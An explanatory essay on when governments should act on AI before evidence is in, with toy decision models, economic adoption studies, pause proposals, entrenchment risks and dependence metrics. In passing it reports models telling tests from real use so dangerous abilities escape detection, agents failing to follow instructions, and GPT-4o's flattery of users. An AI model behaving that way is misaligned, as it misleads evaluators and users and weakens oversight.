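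The evidence on how AI affects learning is still mixed. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) mentions studies in which AI tutors helped students and others that linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. Both cities plan to write longer-term policies during the school year, and New York expects recommendations in April 2027. Mills Rodrigo predicts that any attempt to lift the restrictions, as in 2023, will meet organized opposition, because parents and teachers have since built a movement around the restrictions.

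## Whether to act on AI before the evidence is in

New York and Los Angeles restricted AI in their schools while researchers still disagreed about its effect on learning. Governments also have to decide whether to act on AI in general before the evidence is in, a problem that two international groups of scientists call the "evidence dilemma".

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks "is slow to emerge and difficult to assess", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people open to serious harm. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 experts, similarly warns that by the time the evidence exists, it may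 be too late to use it. The two reports are not fully independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other.

This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but Bengio and colleagues add that a bad rule can become entrenched too. The American military specifications that effectively required a CFC solvent are an example.

Evidence may also arrive late because the technology has already moved on, according to the summary of the panel's findings in UN News (2026). The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if research on an agent's effects takes two years, the newest agents will by then handle tasks between 11 (2^(24/7)) and 64 (2^(24/4)) times as long. The research may describe an agent that hardly anyone still uses. The problem in that case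 is outdated knowledge rather than entrenchment, though both can occur together if people keep replacing the model but never give up the habit of using one.

Testing before release helps less than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. The first edition of their report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes two kinds of policy that may ease the dilemma. The first kind takes effect when new evidence of a risk appears, and the second requires developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. The two differ in who bears the burden of proof, which was also the main issue in the 1925 debate over leaded gasoline.

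UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when the panel's report came out, UN News reported. The panel itself does not recommend policies. Guterres's advice does not follow from the dilemma, which gives a reason against acting early as well as one against acting late.

### What the timing turns on

Suppose a government is deciding whether to put an AI tutor in all its schools. The tutor would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but has a 20% chance of also doing harm worth 40 per period. Once schools depend on the tutor, removing it costs *K*, which covers retraining teachers and restoring the old courses. *K* can be anything up to 30, because above that the government would do better to keep even a harmful tutor, whose net harm is 40 − 10 = 30 per period.

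If every school adopts the tutor at once, the first period is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 on average. By the end of it, any harm is plain. The second period brings another 10 if the tutor is harmless, and costs *K* if the government has to remove it:

full deployment = 2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2*K* = 10 − 0.2*K*

The government could instead keep the tutor out for the first period and hope that outside research settles the question. Let *q* be the chance that it does. If the research succeeds, the government adopts the tutor only if it is harmless, which is worth 8 on average. If the research fails, the government adopts the tutor anyway in the second period, which is worth 2:

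waiting = 8*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 6*q*

Or it could try the tutor in one school in ten. The trial brings a tenth of the first period's value, and removing the tutor afterwards costs a tenth of *K*. If the trial is certain to reveal any harm:

trial = 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.02*K* = 8.2 − 0.02*K*

| Option | *K* = 5 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 20 | *K* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 9.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
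| Waiting, if research has an even chance of success | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trial that reveals any harm | 8.1 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Trial that reveals nothing | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The trial is better than full deployment only when *K* is above 10. Below that, a mistake is easy enough to undo that a trial isn't worth giving up most of the first period's benefits. Waiting is better than a good trial only if the research is almost certain to succeed. Even at *K* = 30, *q* would have to be above 93%.

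If the trial reveals nothing, the government knows no more in the second period than it did at the start, so the trial is worth 0.2 + 2 = 2.2, less than full deployment at any *K*. At *K* = 30, the trial needs a better than one in three chance of revealing harm to be worth more than full deployment, and at *K* = 20 it needs a 68% chance. Small trials are likely to miss harms that depend on how many people use a technology. An AI tutor that makes children stop helping one another with homework, for example, might do little damage until most of the class uses it.

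Some harms, like those of lead, appear too slowly for even full deployment to reveal them in time. If the first period ends before the damage shows, full deployment is worth 2 + 2 = 4 whatever *K* is. Waiting is then better if research has more than a one in three chance of success.

The size of the harm matters too. If it is 400 per period instead of 40, the first period of full deployment is worth 10 − 80 = −70. The trial, which exposes a tenth of the schools, is worth at most −7 + 8 = 1. A government that waits would leave the tutor out unless research showed it was safe, so waiting is worth 8*q*. This matches the trial's maximum if the research has a one in eight chance of success. When the possible harm is very large, learning by use can do more harm than the knowledge is worth.

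### Slow adoption or fast learning

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. According to Business and Finance, the economist Daron Acemoglu was among them, and there was no sign that a pause followed. Economists then began to model when slowing a promising technology makes sense.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". A disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable, and some sectors can't switch back to the old one. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

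Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that there will be a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. After *t* years without one, the chance is

0.2e^(−*t*/20) / (0.2e^(−*t*/20) + 0.8)

which is about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Each sector that uses the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to go back. The best plan is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, move slowly at first and speed up later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60.

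Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because faster improvement also makes a disaster more damaging, while a short delay matters little compared with a long future of rapid growth. But the 60-year figure depends heavily on their discount rate of 4%, the rate at which they mark down future gains and losses. If damage grows at 2.6% a year forever, its discounted total is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times the first year's damage. If it grows at 3.8%, the total is 500 times. The case for slower adoption is more believable than the number of years, and it applies only when the damage would exceed the technology's benefits. For smaller harms, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

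Companies in the model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform could profit from spreading disinformation even though this could be disastrous for democracy. A single tax on the technology would slow every sector without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting the less dangerous sectors adopt freely and making the others wait until a set date.

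Their example of a use that may be impossible to reverse is chatbots in secondary schools. New York and Los Angeles have since shown that a district can remove chatbots from its own computers, though not from students' phones. This suggests that the model's 50% chance of being stuck with a use could be too high in some cases, and that many uses can be partly reversed, which the model doesn't allow for.

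The model also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows how much the results depend on it. In his own two-period model, people can discover harm only through use, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology. If half have adopted it, there is a 50% chance of discovering any harm it does.

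Under this assumption, if a share *x* of schools adopts the tutor in the first period, the total value is

2 + 8*x* − 0.2*Kx*²

and the best share is 20/*K*, or every school if *K* is 20 or less. Even at *K* = 30, the government should start with two thirds of the schools. A trial in one school in ten would probably miss the harm, and is worth less than 3.

Learning can justify adoption even when the first period is expected to lose money. Without learning, the tutor would be worth adopting only if the chance of harm were below 25%. If removal is free and use reveals whether the tutor is harmful, the limit rises to 40%, because the government risks one bad period for the chance of a good one afterwards. Gans finds that when adoption can't be reversed, learning by use makes an optimist more cautious but can give a pessimist a reason to try some of the technology.

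The disagreement is mostly about facts, and whether to act early depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for medicines and physical products, which behave much the same after release, but less well for products that people respond to by changing their behavior, such as a new social media algorithm. OpenAI's GPT-4o update fits his view, because staff confirmed the model's flattery only after millions of people had access to it. But OpenAI could undo the update in a day. Gans's case for speed is much weaker for an open-weight model, which no one can withdraw, or for a harm so large that a single occurrence is unacceptable.

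### Limits now, quick reactions or time to adapt

People who want early limits are usually worried about harms this large. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, require AI companies to disclose more, and spread power over more companies and countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would restrict the scale of AI training and some research but let people keep using today's applications, which would make the plan less disruptive for them.

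These proposals are reasonable if the danger is as great as their supporters believe, because human extinction can't be tested on a small scale. But the chance of such a disaster is much harder to estimate than the chance of engine knock or an ozone hole, and each year of delay means lost benefits. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe, but warns that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. It proposes preparing now for some risks and deferring others until there is more evidence about the AI abilities they would require. This works only if safety research keeps up with advances in the models.

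An early limit can also be adjustable. The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, health care and education. It also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under supervision before selling them. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* presents this combination as an answer to Collingridge, because officials can guide a test and suspend or end it if serious problems appear. But a law passed early does not necessarily take effect early. According to Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, the amended act's main requirements for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

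Supporters of quick reaction would rather let people use AI and deal with the harms that appear. This is less burdensome than prevention when most feared harms never happen, but it requires preparation. Gans discusses a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which governments would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to meet them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Gans also wants public money for kinds of AI that the market neglects, so that a substitute exists if the dominant kind proves harmful. He cites nuclear power as a case where nobody kept the alternatives available.

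He points out that money spent on limiting the damage reduces the harm from being wrong but also makes early discovery less valuable. If the government can already protect children from most of the tutor's possible harm, it has less reason to rush the tutor into schools to find out whether the harm is real.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect more time than either group does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took decades to change the economy. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products as separate stages. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not cause a sudden change in hospitals or courts.

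They therefore recommend reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from shocks. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they argue, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. They consider this the most likely middle course but do not claim to be certain.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish highly consequential tasks from the rest, so the speed of adoption so far is weak evidence against them. The UN panel reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and that more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, but that includes uses like asking for a recipe, which don't require an institution such as a hospital to reorganize. The Pentagon is a better test. Claude became part of its targeting system within about two years of first use, not decades. But the Pentagon then replaced Claude in about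 seven months, which suggests that a large organization can adapt quickly when it must.

Slow diffusion also helps only if somebody uses the time. Governments had decades to study the effects of leaded gasoline, but they left the research to the industry.

Of the three approaches, quick reaction seems best for a hosted model whose possible harms are limited and easy to see. It is a poor plan for weights that anyone can copy or for an irreversible disaster, and the case for early limits is stronger there. Slow diffusion is more a prediction than a policy, so a government that relies on it should check whether it is happening.

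### What could become entrenched next

Data centers have most of the features Collingridge associated with inflexible technologies. They are large, expensive and dependent on specialized infrastructure, such as power lines and cooling systems. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) cite a McKinsey estimate that demand from the world's data centers will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 by 2030, and that AI could account for around 70% of the capacity. They recommend assessing the environmental effects before any major expansion, when a government can still refuse permission or change the plan.

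Debt makes such a building harder to abandon. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and its owner borrows $8 billion at 6% over 15 years. The owner must then pay about $820 million a year, whether or not anyone uses the machines. If demand is lower than forecast, the owner has reason to cut prices and look for new uses, much like the power companies in Collingridge's hedging circle. A rule that halved the use of AI would also threaten the lenders, giving them a reason to oppose it.

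But a data center commits its owner only to computing. The same machines can run a corrected model, whereas a reactor can't change its coolant. The debt is therefore likely to make AI use as a whole harder to reduce, without making any one model much harder to replace.

A **personal agent**, which runs errands for one person, may need access to that person's email, calendar and bank account. The UN panel warns that nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of cases where they have not is growing.

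Such an agent becomes harder to replace as its user connects more accounts. Moving 12 accounts to another company's agent, at ten minutes each, would take two hours, which is a nuisance but not a serious obstacle. The agent's record of the user's preferences may be much harder to move. After a few years the user may also have forgotten which account pays which bill. Shops and banks could also redesign their services for agents and neglect the versions people use themselves, which would make it difficult to live without an agent, even for people who never wanted one.

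Governments could act on this early without predicting which harms will appear. They could require agents to store permissions and preferences in a common format, and to let users cancel all of an agent's access at once. These measures would probably be cheap to introduce while few people rely on agents, and they would make it easier to leave an agent that proves unreliable.

**AI that does AI research** could become the hardest of the three to remove. A company that withdraws a faulty customer service model can use its other models to build a replacement. If the faulty model does the company's own research, withdrawing it would slow both safety research and the work of fixing the model. Researchers who have delegated most of their experiments may also lose the practice they need to check the results. And a company that was alone in giving up such a model would fall behind its competitors,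 as social media companies fear they would if they changed their feeds.

Bengio and colleagues say progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030 if AI begins to speed up AI research. There would then be even less time to gather evidence about each new model.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend, and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.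 As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The effect might be small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and other companies have not stopped. According to a report summarized by Fudan University, a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind its competitors without achieving its wider safety aims.

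However, the length of the delay is a poor measure of what Anthropic said it wanted. In the tutor example, waiting is valuable because of what people learn in the meantime. Six weeks is short for alignment research but may be enough to fix known security weaknesses, and a model that is harder to steal is safer whenever it arrives. Whether the delay was worthwhile therefore depends mainly on how Anthropic uses it, which outsiders can't yet judge.

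Anthropic had previously made some temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them "a good first step" in Fortune (2026), but said the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls. The biologists who paused their recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had an easier task, because everyone in a small field joined in.

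A wider slowdown would need preparation, though people disagree about how much. Employees of several AI companies signed a letter asking for more coordination on pacing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports them and argues that without groundwork, companies and governments will be unable to cooperate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already make American companies slow down with little setup time. Both could be right, since ordering a few domestic companies to wait is much simpler than reaching an agreement with China that each side can verify.

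### Signs that AI is becoming entrenched

Liu suggests measuring the delay in government responses to AI-powered robots, and the method would work for other kinds of AI. One can record how long the effects of a deployment take to become visible, how long institutions then take to respond, and how long help takes to reach the people affected. Only responses with real force count, such as enforceable rules, formal reviews or payments, so public statements and preliminary consultations are excluded.

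Entrenchment itself can be measured in similar ways:

| Sign | How to measure it | Example so far |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to run without a given model | Switch it off in a drill and count the days until normal work resumes | The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude |
| Substitutes that are ready | Count the other models already approved and tested for the task | Claude was one of two large generative models on the Pentagon's classified networks |
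| Price of switching | Add the cost of the work to the extra cost of the next-best model | The Pentagon has published no total |
| Hidden use | Find the share of products whose makers can list every model inside | An outside developer discovered the Chinese model in Cursor's Composer 2 |
| Lost skills | Test staff on the same task without AI every year | Pentagon staff returned to handling some data in Excel |
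| Dependence of AI research on AI | Compare research progress with and without the newest model | Anthropic's 14-day wait could provide a first measurement |

Switching a model off as a drill gives the most direct evidence of how much an organization depends on it. Suppose an insurer that settles 1,000 claims a day with its model switches it off. It settles 600 on the first day, then improves steadily with a substitute and is back to 1,000 after 30 days. It has lost about 400 × 30 / 2 = 6,000 claims' worth of work. If it loses 9,000 claims' worth in the same drill a year later, its dependence on the model has grown by half. It can then approve a second model, or keep more staff practised at settling claims, before it actually has to replace the first.

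Croy's objection that nobody has the resources for unlimited monitoring applies to drills too, but an insurer could start with one office for one afternoon. A drill that everyone expects will make switching look easier than it is, because staff can finish urgent work beforehand.

A high figure for dependence isn't necessarily bad. Hospitals depend heavily on electricity, and hardly anyone thinks they should give it up. The figure becomes worrying when it rises faster than the benefits, or when nobody has planned for a failure.

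Regulators also need to know what proportion of AI deployments they are aware of. Liu points out that a government may respond quickly to the deployments it knows about and still be far behind if companies report only a small share of all deployments.
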